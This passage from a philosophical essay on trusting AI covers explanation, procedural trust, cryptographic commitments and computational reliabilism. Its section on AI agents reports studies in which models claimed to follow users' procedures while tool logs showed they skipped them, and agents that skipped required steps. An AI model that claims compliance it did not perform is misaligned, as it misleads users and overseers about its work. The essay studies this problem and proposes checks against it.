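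Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in at least some situations. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, investigators had to know that one faulty sensor could have this effect. It would not have been enough to say that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

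Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explanations of this kind can apply to people too, as when a neurological disorder explains why someone swears involuntarily. But scientists understand the brain's design much less well than engineers understand most algorithms, and engineers can change an algorithm far more easily. This control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, so by default they should demand more transparency from algorithms than from other people. They can demand less if the default would keep a very useful system out of use. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people's right to privacy may give their minds a protection from scrutiny that machines lack.

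Their second argument concerns systems like the network that recognizes dogs. If people cannot put into words what such a network responds to, they cannot truthfully attribute beliefs or reasons to it, so they cannot give the explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. A simpler explanation may approximate what the network does without being faithful to it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for these systems people must fall back on explanations of the design. But engineers chose the Boeing system's design and could describe it, whereas much of what matters in a trained network lies in weights that nobody chose. An account of the network's layers and training data may explain why it often fails on one group of patients, but will rarely explain a single diagnosis.

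In the sepsis case, Zerilli and colleagues are right that the hospital doesn't need an account of the physician's neurons. If such hunches have usually been right, hers is a good enough reason to order blood tests at once, and so is an unexplained warning from a machine with an equally good record. But she can answer questions that a system which only returns a label cannot. If a colleague asks whether she knew that the patient had just climbed four flights of stairs, she can say no and examine him again. She may be wrong about what caused her hunch, but she usually knows whether she had a particular piece of information.

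If a doctor's diagnosis is wrong, the hospital can review her cases and give her more training, but it can't inspect the process that misled her. The hospital can recover the scan, software version and settings behind a machine's wrong diagnosis, and the vendor can check whether the training data included enough patients like the one misdiagnosed. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument gives the hospital and the vendor good reason to keep and use these records, even if nobody can ever explain why the machine returned that diagnosis.

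The hospital let the physician act on her hunches only after she had passed examinations and treated patients under supervision for years. Applying the same standard to the machine would mean checking how it had performed on patients like the hospital's own, and checking again after every major update.

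## Trusting a procedure rather than a person or a result

Procedural trust means trusting a procedure, and trusting that someone followed it, rather than trusting a person or a particular result. If the hospital tests its diagnostic system on its own patients and repeats the tests after every major update, the physician can trust the testing as well as the system. She may not know who carries out the tests, and a single diagnosis won't show her whether they were done properly. A patient who takes a pill from a sealed packet also trusts a procedure, since he has never met the chemist who tested the batch and cannot test the pill himself.

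### Where the term comes from

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, distinguish four types of trust that people may have in AI. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Rational trust is based on calculating the likely benefits. Affinitive trust is based on a feeling that the other party is friendly or shares one's values. Procedural trust is based on procedures and other formal systems that limit the risk of trusting. Stern and Coleman (2015) set out these four types in *The Multidimensionality of Trust*, a paper on how people can work together to manage natural resources such as forests.

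In that field, a government agency, a timber company and local residents may have to agree on a plan even though they distrust one another. Stern and Baird (2015), in *Trust ecology and the resilience of natural resource management institutions*, call the fourth type "systems-based" trust, and think it develops when everyone involved regards the rules as legitimate. The parties then need less trust in one another, and their cooperation can survive a change of staff. But this only works if each can assume the others will follow the rules.

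According to Duenser and Douglas, an organisation can signal that it is trustworthy by announcing that it follows a set of procedures. A user may therefore distrust a company but have procedural trust in the regulations that govern it. Duenser and Douglas think published principles of AI ethics could support trust in the same way, but the effect may be limited while developers face few legal or professional penalties for ignoring them. Announcing principles takes little effort, and a company that ignores them can still announce them.

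Lee and See's review of trust in automation divides the grounds for trust differently, into performance, process and purpose. The physician's trust is based on performance if it comes from how often the system has been right, on process if it comes from understanding how the system works, and on purpose if it comes from knowing why the designers built it. Procedural trust is closest to process, but someone can understand exactly how a procedure works and still not know whether anyone followed it in a particular case. Duenser and Douglas instead treat all three as grounds for rational trust.

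In his history *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials and professionals came to depend on explicit rules of calculation mainly when outsiders would not accept their judgement. British actuaries in the 1850s could still tell a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position in the twentieth century. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies kept challenging its projects, and it responded with increasingly detailed rules for weighing costs against benefits. On Porter's account, following rules can take the place of trust in a person. The replacement is never complete, because somebody still has to choose the rules and apply them. An expert who must follow a rule also cannot use knowledge that the rule leaves out.

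### Fair procedures and accurate ones

In Stern and Baird's account, trust in a procedure depends on whether people see it as fair. They cite Tom Tyler's 1990 research on why people obey the law. Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that their opinion of these authorities depended heavily on whether the procedures had seemed fair, not just on whether they had got what they wanted.

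Tyler's finding is about what makes people accept a decision, whereas the physician wants to know whether a diagnosis is true. A procedure can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. If two patients have an equal claim to the last intensive care bed, both families might accept a coin toss, but a coin toss can't show which patient has pneumonia. Conversely, a hospital that secretly searched its patients' phones might learn accurately which of them had been drinking, but the patients would be right to object.

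Stern and Baird list several sources of legitimacy, including drafting the rules jointly, making decisions openly, and sharing power. Sharing power does not make a scan easier to read, but openness can improve accuracy as well as acceptance because it lets other people find mistakes. Even so, if a survey shows that patients think a hospital's testing is fair, that is not evidence that the tests would detect a bad system.

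### The argument for facts that someone can check

Even a user who cares only about accuracy has a reason to look beyond results, and the argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

- Users cannot check many results one by one.
- A record of past results supports conclusions only about similar cases.
- Knowledge of the procedure supports conclusions about a wider range of cases.
- A system's own report that it followed the procedure is weak evidence that it did.
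- A user who trusts a procedure therefore needs facts about it, including whether the system followed it, that somebody can check independently.

Some results are easy to check. If a program returns 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can multiply them, and it makes no difference how the program found them. But a prediction about cancer can take years to check, and the only way to check a claim that 50 files contain no errors is to do the work again. A winning lottery number doesn't show whether the draw was fair, since a rigged draw can produce the same number. In these cases, people have to rely on something other than the result.

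A record of past results often helps. Suppose the physician's system made no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of such a record, so she can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if all 300 patients were adults, she has learned very little about how the system performs on children. No two patients are exactly alike, so every use of a record goes beyond the cases in it, and someone has to know which differences matter. A new make of scanner might affect the diagnoses, depending on how the system processes images, but new paint in the scanning room will not. Even a user who relies on a record therefore needs a rough idea of the procedure that produced it.

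More detailed knowledge of the procedure can let users predict its output in cases unlike those they have seen. Suppose a program recommends 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 400 mg. A pharmacist who has seen its output for 1,000 patients, all weighing between 50 and 80 kg, has no evidence of the maximum and may expect it to recommend 500 mg for a patient who weighs 100 kg. If she has read the rule, she knows that it will recommend 400 mg.

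Evidence about a procedure can also come from everyone who has followed it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) cites a study of the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, in which the complication rate across eight hospitals fell from 11 to 7 per cent. A newly qualified surgeon has no record of her own, but if she uses the checklist properly, other surgeons' results are some evidence about hers.

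But a procedure that looks sensible may not work. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a sign of danger. A 1989 trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths. Knowing the steps of a procedure supports wider conclusions only if there is also evidence that those steps lead to the right answer. This evidence is limited for a neural network, because people can tell so little from its weights about how it will respond to a new kind of scan. Knowing the procedure is more useful for the steps around the network, such as requiring a radiologist to record her own reading before she sees the system's diagnosis.

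The premise about self-reports depends on who is reporting and why. As with Goldman's test for agreement between experts, what matters is the ratio

P(report of compliance | the procedure took place) / P(report of compliance | it did not).

Suppose a nurse ticks the box for "hands washed" 98 per cent of the time when he has washed them and 90 per cent of the time when he has not. The ratio of these rates is about 1.09, so a colleague who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that he had washed them should raise her estimate only to about 52 per cent when she sees the tick. If spot checks and penalties cut the second rate to 10 per cent, the tick would raise her estimate to about 91 per cent. A self-report is weak evidence when it would have been much the same whatever had happened. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is true of AI systems' self-reports.

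The conclusion follows only for users who rely on the procedure. The physician can rely on performance alone if she has a long record for one unchanged version of the system and her next patient closely resembles the patients in that record. She also does not have to check the facts about the procedure herself, as long as somebody else can check them, does so, and would tell her about a problem.

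### Proving that an organisation applied its rule

Some organisations have good reasons to keep their rules secret. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats would avoid showing them. But a woman picked for an audit may wonder whether she was picked by the rule or by an official with a grudge. Publishing the rule would not settle this, because she still could not tell whether anyone had used it in her case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organisation could prove that it had followed a rule without revealing it.

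"Accountable Algorithms" argues that automated decisions should have procedural regularity, which means each person knows that the same procedure was used for her as for everyone else, and that nobody designed it to disadvantage her in particular. This requires the authority to use the same rule for every decision and to record the whole rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. Each decision must be reproducible from the rule and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random numbers the process uses.

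Their main tool is the cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A program takes a file and produces a short string and an opening key. The string reveals nothing about the file, so the authority can publish it. Anyone who later receives the file and the key can confirm that they match the string, and finding a different file that matches the same string is practically impossible.

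Suppose the authority's secret rule is to audit everyone whose deductions exceed 40 per cent of their income. It could then proceed as follows:

1. In January, before any tax returns arrive, it publishes A, a commitment to the rule.
2. A shopkeeper reports an income of 50,000 and deductions of 22,000. The authority publishes B, a commitment to these figures.
3. The authority runs the rule. The deductions are 44 per cent of income, so the decision is to audit, and it publishes C, a commitment to that decision.
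4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which is a proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that applying the rule sealed in A to the figures sealed in B gives the decision sealed in C.
5. Anyone who doubts this can run a program that verifies the proof.

If the authority gives the shopkeeper the key to B, she can confirm that it used the figures on her return. She still does not know the rule, but she knows that the authority fixed it in January and uses the same A for everybody. A court could later order the authority to open A.

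Commitments would be less useful without the proof. Kroll and colleagues point out that an organisation could seal nonsense in the envelope or destroy the key. When it then failed to open the commitment, everyone would know it had misbehaved, but not how. With the proof, the public can check each decision without waiting for the organisation to open the envelope.

Random choices need one more step, as Kroll and colleagues explain using the American diversity visa lottery. Full disclosure of an ordinary lottery program would not show that a result was genuine, because the program produces different numbers each time it runs. One solution is for the agency to commit to a secret number, then combine it with a number someone draws in public. The agency can't predict the public number, and whoever draws it doesn't know the agency's. Once both are known, anyone can rerun the lottery and get the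 same winners.

The shopkeeper still can't tell from this whether 40 per cent is a sensible threshold. If high deductions usually result from a bad year, the authority will consistently audit honest shopkeepers. Kroll and colleagues accept this and say that showing a rule is well justified is a separate task. Similarly, they say that software verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but that the specification may still be unlawful or unwise.

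Similar tools can prove some facts about a rule's content, such as that it ignores race, but a rule can ignore race and still discriminate. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. If tax inspectors have mostly audited immigrants' shops, most of the fraud they found will have been there. A rule based on those audits may keep sending inspectors to the same streets, and a proof that they followed the rule won't reveal the problem.

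Consistency still helps a user who wants to know what is true. A person can correct for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy, but not for one that somebody keeps adjusting. Likewise, the physician's figures for her system's reliability apply only to the version they were measured on. If the vendor published a commitment to each version and proved which one had produced each diagnosis, she would at least know whether this morning's diagnosis came from the version with the good record. Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and this is likely to be true for a very large neural network. A hospital could settle for the commitment alone and have someone periodically compare it with the installed software.

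### Whether AI agents follow the procedures they are given

Cryptographic proofs suit rules that a computer can execute exactly, but people usually instruct AI agents (language models that can operate other software) in ordinary language. The physician might ask an agent to open each of the 50 documents in a patient's record separately before it writes a summary. The summary may look the same whether or not the agent did so. But the software that runs the agent can log every tool the agent uses, and someone can compare this log with the agent's claims.

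Shin made this comparison in *The Compliance Gap*, a May 2026 preprint covering 2,031 sessions. He defines the gap as the percentage of sessions in which a model's text claims to follow the user's procedure, minus the percentage in which the log shows that it did. In the main experiment, six models each had to check 50 files and could open them one at a time or use a batch-processing tool. Each model had ten sessions with each of four prompts. The table gives the average percentage of files that a model opened individually.

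| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | Default ("check these files") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

Shin emphasises the default column, where no model opened the files individually in any of the 60 sessions, although the models claimed compliance in their text at least 90 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

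This result is hard to interpret, because Shin describes the default prompt only as "check these files". If the models received no other instruction, they did not disobey anyone by using the batch tool. The claims of compliance suggest that they were also told to open the files individually, which would make the finding much more serious. The results are clearer for the prompt that prohibited batch reading. Four of the six models opened at least 90 per cent of the files individually, while GPT-4o opened none that way and Llama only 10 per cent. A user who gives an explicit instruction has some reason to expect compliance, but how much depends greatly on the model. In a separate experiment, a single correction during the session made the models comply in all 30 default sessions.

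Compliance also varied with the task. On average, the models complied 97 per cent of the time when Shin told them to record a reason for each decision, and 63 per cent when he told them to report their findings on each file before moving on to the next. They complied 20 per cent of the time when they had to read three sources separately before comparing them, and 4 per cent when they had to find and mask personal information before analysing a document. The masking task had no batch tool, so the models were not skipping the step to use one as a shortcut.

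Shin attributes the pattern to training in which people rate a model's text. Raters can see and reward a detailed reason, but they cannot see whether the model masked the names first. This explanation fits the results, but they cover only five types of task, and he did not test it by training the models differently.

He also removed the batch tool for three of the models. The share of files they opened individually rose from 0 to 74.7 per cent on average, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini reaching 100 per cent and Llama 24 per cent. This is not very surprising, because without the batch tool the models could do little except open files individually or leave them unopened. But it is useful to anyone who deploys an agent. For example, a hospital that wants its agent to open documents one at a time can withhold the batch tool, which is more dependable than asking the agent not to use it.

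### What a reader can tell from the text

Shin next asked whether people could recognise compliance without seeing the log. Ten non-expert volunteers judged whether 29 pairs of sessions showed genuine, partial or false compliance. He excluded one volunteer, who had information about the tool use, from the main result. The other nine read only the text and barely agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.13, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model had complied in 15 cases, and the majority of raters did not recognise any of them.

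Shin takes this to confirm that the text does not reveal what the model did. But someone guessing at random among the three categories would get about five of the 15 right, and would miss all of them only about once in 440 attempts. The raters seem to have been too suspicious, or the text misled them. Six language models that judged the same items were right between 40 and 53 per cent of the time on average, and 60 per cent at best, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. These preliminary figures suggest that the text carried some information that the raters failed to use.

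Shin also offers a mathematical proof that nobody, human or machine, can detect the gap from text alone. Let B be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it did not, and let p be the probability that it did, given the text. The difference B − p is the part of the agent's behaviour that the text does not predict. Shin assumes this difference is statistically independent of the text and concludes that no reader of the text can learn anything about it.

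The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption. If one text makes compliance 90 per cent likely, B − p is either 0.1 or −0.9, and if another makes it 30 per cent likely, B − p is either 0.7 or −0.3, so B − p depends on the text. Unless the text settles the matter completely, the assumption holds for a yes-or-no question only if every text makes compliance equally likely. That would mean the text is uninformative, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. A weaker claim is still true. If an agent would produce the same text whether or not it followed the procedure, nobody can tell from the text which it did.

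A second proof is meant to show that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. Such a reward is the same whether an agent did the work or produced the same words without doing it. That alone does not make agents take shortcuts, so Shin has to add the premise that shortcuts are easier. Developers also train agents on tasks where software checks the result, for example by running the code an agent wrote. These rewards depend on more than text, though they may still not reflect how the agent got the result.

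The study has a single author, and all six models date from 2024 or 2025, so it is poor evidence of how often current agents break their promises. Two other benchmarks from 2026 support the broader finding that agents often depart from procedures. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times each on 285 tasks with written procedures, and none reached very high compliance. In 76 per cent of the failed checks, the agent had left out a step that was required either on its own or before or after another step. Weaker models tended to change a record before looking anything up.

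*AgentLTL* (2026) compares agents' logs with rules written in formal logic, such as a rule that one step must come before another. Some agents gave the correct answer without taking the steps that would support it, which a test of final answers alone would count as a success. When software enforced the rules while the agents worked, weaker models were less likely to stop too early, and their answers were correct at least as often. Training the models on the rules improved both accuracy and compliance, even on types of task not included in the training. These findings cover what agents did, not what they claimed to have done, so the evidence for false promises still comes mainly from Shin.

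Breaking a procedure doesn't always make the answer worse. A batch tool might find every error an agent would find by opening the files one at a time. But if a physician asked for the files to be read one at a time because her last agent kept overlooking documents in the middle of the record, an answer that merely sounds thorough will not reassure her. She should ask for the log, provided the agent cannot alter it.

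The log will show that the agent opened a document, but not whether it used the contents. Shin dealt with this by planting errors in the files and counting how many the models detected. The hospital could do the same with test records, for instance by putting a penicillin allergy on page 31 and checking whether the summary mentions it.

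## Whether a reliable but opaque system deserves trust

A hospital can plant a penicillin allergy in a test record to check whether its agent notices it, but the test doesn't show how the agent's model works. Some philosophers think a user needs only enough evidence of this kind. On their view, a physician may believe an opaque system's diagnosis as long as the system is reliable, and requiring her to see the reasons for it as well could harm her patients.

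### The case against requiring transparency

Much of the case for trusting a reliable but opaque system comes from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them were more likely to develop lung cancer and to die.

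The argument from these cases to AI runs as follows:

- A good explanation of a decision requires fairly complete knowledge of the causes involved, such as engineers have when they design a bridge.
- Medical knowledge of causes is often patchy, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a treatment or diagnosis is right.
- Careful testing can show that something works even if nobody knows why.
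- If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will suffer from errors that the better system would have avoided.
- Where knowledge of causes is poor, hospitals should therefore not insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy.

This is a good argument against a blanket rule, but the comparison with drugs makes AI systems look better than they should. Aspirin will be the same chemical next year, whereas a vendor can change a model overnight. Researchers who run a drug trial also normally report who took part, what they took and what happened to them, so patients who take lithium benefit from a good deal of transparency, even though none of it concerns how the drug works.

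In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), a paper mainly about military systems, Wood claims that trust "does not demand transparency, and arguably never has". He imagines an opaque weapons system that has worked as intended under every condition its testers could devise, and that holds back when a target is unclear or an attack would kill many civilians. Soldiers could reasonably regard it as capable, reliable and even, in a loose sense, ethical. Wood adds that people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. He thinks trust often comes more from familiarity than from transparency. For example, pilots can sense that something is wrong with their aircraft without being able to say how they know, and a dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would.

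But trust formed without transparency can be poorly calibrated. Wood notes that pet owners are not always very good at predicting what their animals will do, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. Familiarity may therefore strengthen a user's trust without improving its resolution. The weapons system is a better example, because the soldiers' trust in it would rest on how well it performs. There is a well-known theory of why good performance could be enough.

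### Process reliabilism and its computational version

Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. As Frise (2018) summarises it, a belief is justified if and only if it results from a reliable belief-forming process, which is one that tends to produce true beliefs. A man who sees his sister across the street is justified in believing that she is there, even if he knows nothing about retinas, because eyesight usually produces true beliefs about such things. If he correctly guesses that a horse will win, his belief is still unjustified, because guesses tend to be false. The theory is externalist, meaning that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief.

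Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. In their example, an unreliable espresso machine may make a good cup by luck, but only a reliable one is likely to make a good cup again tomorrow. Similarly, a poor diagnostic system may be right about today's patient, but that gives the physician little reason to believe its result for the next one.

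Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of justification:

- On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reasons to believe that this account is correct.
- On computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Such a system produces outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

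The physician fails the transparency test but may well pass the reliabilist one. For Durán, a system is reliable if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever arise. A good track record is not enough, because a bad system can get a run of diagnoses right by luck.

### The indicators

Reliability indicators are the methods, measurements, practices and kinds of expertise that support the claim that a system is reliable. Durán compares them to the reasons people rely on a microscope, which include the laws of optics used in its design, the observer's skill, and a scientific community able to judge the observer's reports. He sorts the indicators for algorithms into three types.

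*Technical performance* covers how well people built and tested the system. For a program that predicts the course of a disease, one indicator of good technical performance is that its predictions match the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, lacked several such indicators. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and no independent safety mechanism stopped it when the software failed and gave patients overdoses.

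*Scientific practice* covers whether the system uses established knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system represents known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, including baricitinib's effect on a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán imagines a second system that identifies the same drug purely by analysing data. He thinks researchers would be less justified in believing the second system, at least until clinical trials supported its answer.

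Durán uses the term *social construction of reliability* for the way scientists and other communities come to accept or reject a system and its outputs. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. The team that had used BenevolentAI accepted limits on when its output was reliable. According to Durán, this debate helped settle how much evidence researchers needed before accepting the system's outputs, and which errors they could tolerate.

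Acceptance by a community is the least dependable of these indicators. Surgeons accepted radical mastectomy for decades, but their agreement wasn't good evidence for it, because for a long time they were unlikely to abandon the operation even if it was no better than the alternatives. Durán accepts that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that the importance of each varies from case to case, but he doesn't provide a method for weighing them.

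### The network said to recognise criminals

Durán's main example of accuracy without reliability is the face-classifying network mentioned earlier. Wu and Zhang built it in 2016 using more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network classified each face as "criminal" or "non-criminal" using features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

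The 95 per cent figure comes from an AUC of 0.954, which Durán treats as the share of faces the network classified correctly. But an AUC, which Steyvers and colleagues used to measure discrimination, shows only how well the network's scores separated the two groups. The share classified correctly also depends on the threshold for calling someone a criminal.

Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels to rule out that it had merely fitted quirks of their data. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the two groups of photographs really differed, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. If the two groups had come from different cameras, for example, the network could have learned to tell the cameras apart, and random labels would have destroyed that pattern too. Wu and Zhang did try to allow for lighting, angle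 and clothing, but it is hard to think of every such difference in advance.

Durán objects that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, and that the network has no connection to what psychologists, social scientists and lawyers know about crime. He compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they moved. The comparison is helpful, but someone who used Ptolemy's model to predict where Mars would appear was justified in believing the prediction, though not in believing that Mars went around the Earth. Similarly, the network may have been reliable about which of two groups of photographs a face came from, but the test didn't measure whether it could tell if a stranger is a criminal.

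Even a network that correctly classified 95 per cent of each group would mislead the police if they used it on the public. About 40 per cent of the photographs showed people in the criminal group, but perhaps only 200 in every 10,000 members of the public would belong in it. The network would flag 190 of those 200, along with 490 of the other 9,800, so 72 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

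Durán also doubts that transparency would have helped, because he thinks it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. That objection holds for defending the network, but a critic could learn a lot by looking inside it. If the network turned out to respond to shirt collars, we could reject it without another accuracy test. Durán acknowledges in a note that supporters of AI explanations could make a similar reply.

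### Which cases fix the reliability

The generality problem is that people can describe the process behind any belief more or less broadly, and its reliability may depend on the description. One could describe the process behind this morning's diagnosis as the physician's system reading a scan, as the system reading the scan of a woman over 70, or as the system reading this particular scan. The system's reliability can differ between these descriptions as much as it did between common and rare cases in the earlier example. Under the last description, which fits only this scan, the system is either 100 per cent reliable or completely unreliable. Reliabilists have to say which description determines whether the physician's belief is justified.

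In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch argues that no description gives the right answer for beliefs that people form by a complex inference to the best explanation of their evidence. A physician who combines a system's output with a blood test, the patient's history and her own examination is probably forming such a belief. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in healthcare, describes a practical form of the same difficulty. It argues that what matters is whether a probability can reasonably count as knowledge for this decision, in this patient and under these conditions.

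The physician can get by without a general solution. She needs a class of cases that excludes patients who differ from hers in ways that matter, but is large enough for the system to have been tested on it properly. These aims conflict badly, because each exclusion leaves fewer cases for testing.

Let f be the system's true failure rate, and suppose that it has no failures in n independent tests on randomly chosen cases. The probability of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

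n × log(1 − f) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

When f is small, log(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For the earlier record of 300 cases without an error, it gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a higher error rate would rarely produce such a record, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the limit.

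The limit applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose the 300 patients included 150 women, 30 of them over 70, and only three of these older women were scanned on the hospital's new machine. The table uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is very small.

| Patients in the class | Tests, all without failure | Highest failure rate at 95 per cent confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
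| All patients | 300 | 1.0% |
| Women | 150 | 2.0% |
| Women over 70 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Women over 70 on the new machine | 3 | 63% |

If the patient is a woman over 70 who was scanned on the new machine, the physician has a limit of 1 per cent that may not apply and a limit of 63 per cent that is almost useless. The physician can use the 1 per cent limit, which comes from the larger class, if she has good reason to think that age, sex and type of scanner make no difference. That reason might come from tests of similar systems or, even if she is a reliabilist, from some knowledge of how this one works.

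### How the user can know that the indicators hold

Under Durán's reliabilist definition, even a physician who trusts a system because its screen looks modern is justified in believing its outputs if the system happens to be reliable. This may be a correct account of justification, but she cannot use it to choose a system. To choose one, she needs evidence that the indicators of reliability hold, and Durán accepts that people's limited access to some of these indicators limits what they can claim about reliability.

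Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue that trust in simulations should be based on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. These grounds seem very similar to Durán's indicators. But they also emphasise that scientific investigation has different norms from everyday belief, which is a problem for the view that a process only has to be reliable. A traveller can reasonably believe a stranger who tells her the time without any evidence that his watch is accurate, but an astronomer who reports the time of an eclipse should be able to show that her clock was accurate. A physician deciding whether to operate seems closer to the astronomer, since she has to defend her decision to other people.

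Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, also questions how an indicator's credibility can transfer to a system. This is a fair worry, because excellent programmers sometimes release bad software. Another difficulty is that a device's internal features may be essential to its reliability. Durán describes his indicators as external to the algorithm, but someone has to examine BenevolentAI's design to establish that it represents accepted biology, so looking at the evidence and looking inside the system are less distinct than his two definitions suggest.

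Schmidt and colleagues deny that the doctor in their breast cancer case knows his patient's risk, even if the indicators hold, he has good evidence that they do, and the output is true, because they think he is lucky to be right. They appeal to a version of the safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief, but it would have been false a minute later. On their version, which they call Safety\*, the doctor's belief could easily be false relative to his own perspective, since the system might be malfunctioning and he cannot check.

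A reliabilist can answer that the doctor's system, unlike the stopped clock, is reliable. If the system is working properly and would also have been right had the scan been slightly different, the doctor's belief is safe in the ordinary sense. Safety\* is more demanding because it depends on what the doctor can rule out. He may not need safety\* to act, since a high enough probability can justify treatment even if he does not strictly know the diagnosis.

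An accuracy figure does not show how safe each correct diagnosis is. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time might always fail on the same one patient in 100, or it might have a 1 per cent chance of failing on any patient because of random noise in the scan. The other 99 diagnoses are safe from noise in the first case, whereas noise could have changed any diagnosis in the second. The hospital can find out which kind of system it has without an explanation of the network, by scanning some patients twice or altering their images slightly and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

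When the physician disagrees with her system, reliabilism seems to recommend believing whichever of them is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that hospitals already use AI for high-stakes decisions in which it is unclear whether the physician or the system is more reliable. A hospital may have tested the system on thousands of scans but never tested the physician on any. It could also record how well the two do together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating complementarity, which exists when a person and a system do better together than either does alone, as one more reliability indicator. A hospital should not assume that its physician and system complement each other, since in some experiments such teams did worse on average than their better member.

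### Changed conditions and rare disasters

The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On a 1996 flight, the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket swerved off course, broke up under the stress, and destroyed itself. The software ran as it always had, but its record on Ariane 4 did not apply to the new rocket's flight path.

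Durán (2025) uses this case in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* to discuss how algorithms fail. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he distinguishes calculation errors, unsuitable methods, and changes in the environment, such as people starting to wear masks in front of a system that recognises mouths. Pearl complains that nobody can tell which of these has caused a deep learning system to fail. The Ariane investigators could trace the fault because they could read the code. If the physician's system misses a tumour, she may not know whether to distrust it about this kind of tumour, about scans from this machine, or about everything. Alvarado includes opacity about errors among his challenges to computational reliabilism, and it seems the hardest to answer with a record of successes.

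Durán concludes from the case of IBM's Watson for Oncology that some systems are only locally reliable. Watson, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to what local clinicians thought best. This disagreement shows that a hospital in Seoul could not simply rely on the American results, though it does not prove that Watson was wrong, since accepted treatments differ between countries. Similarly, users of an updated system cannot simply rely on the old version's results unless someone has shown that the two versions behave alike.

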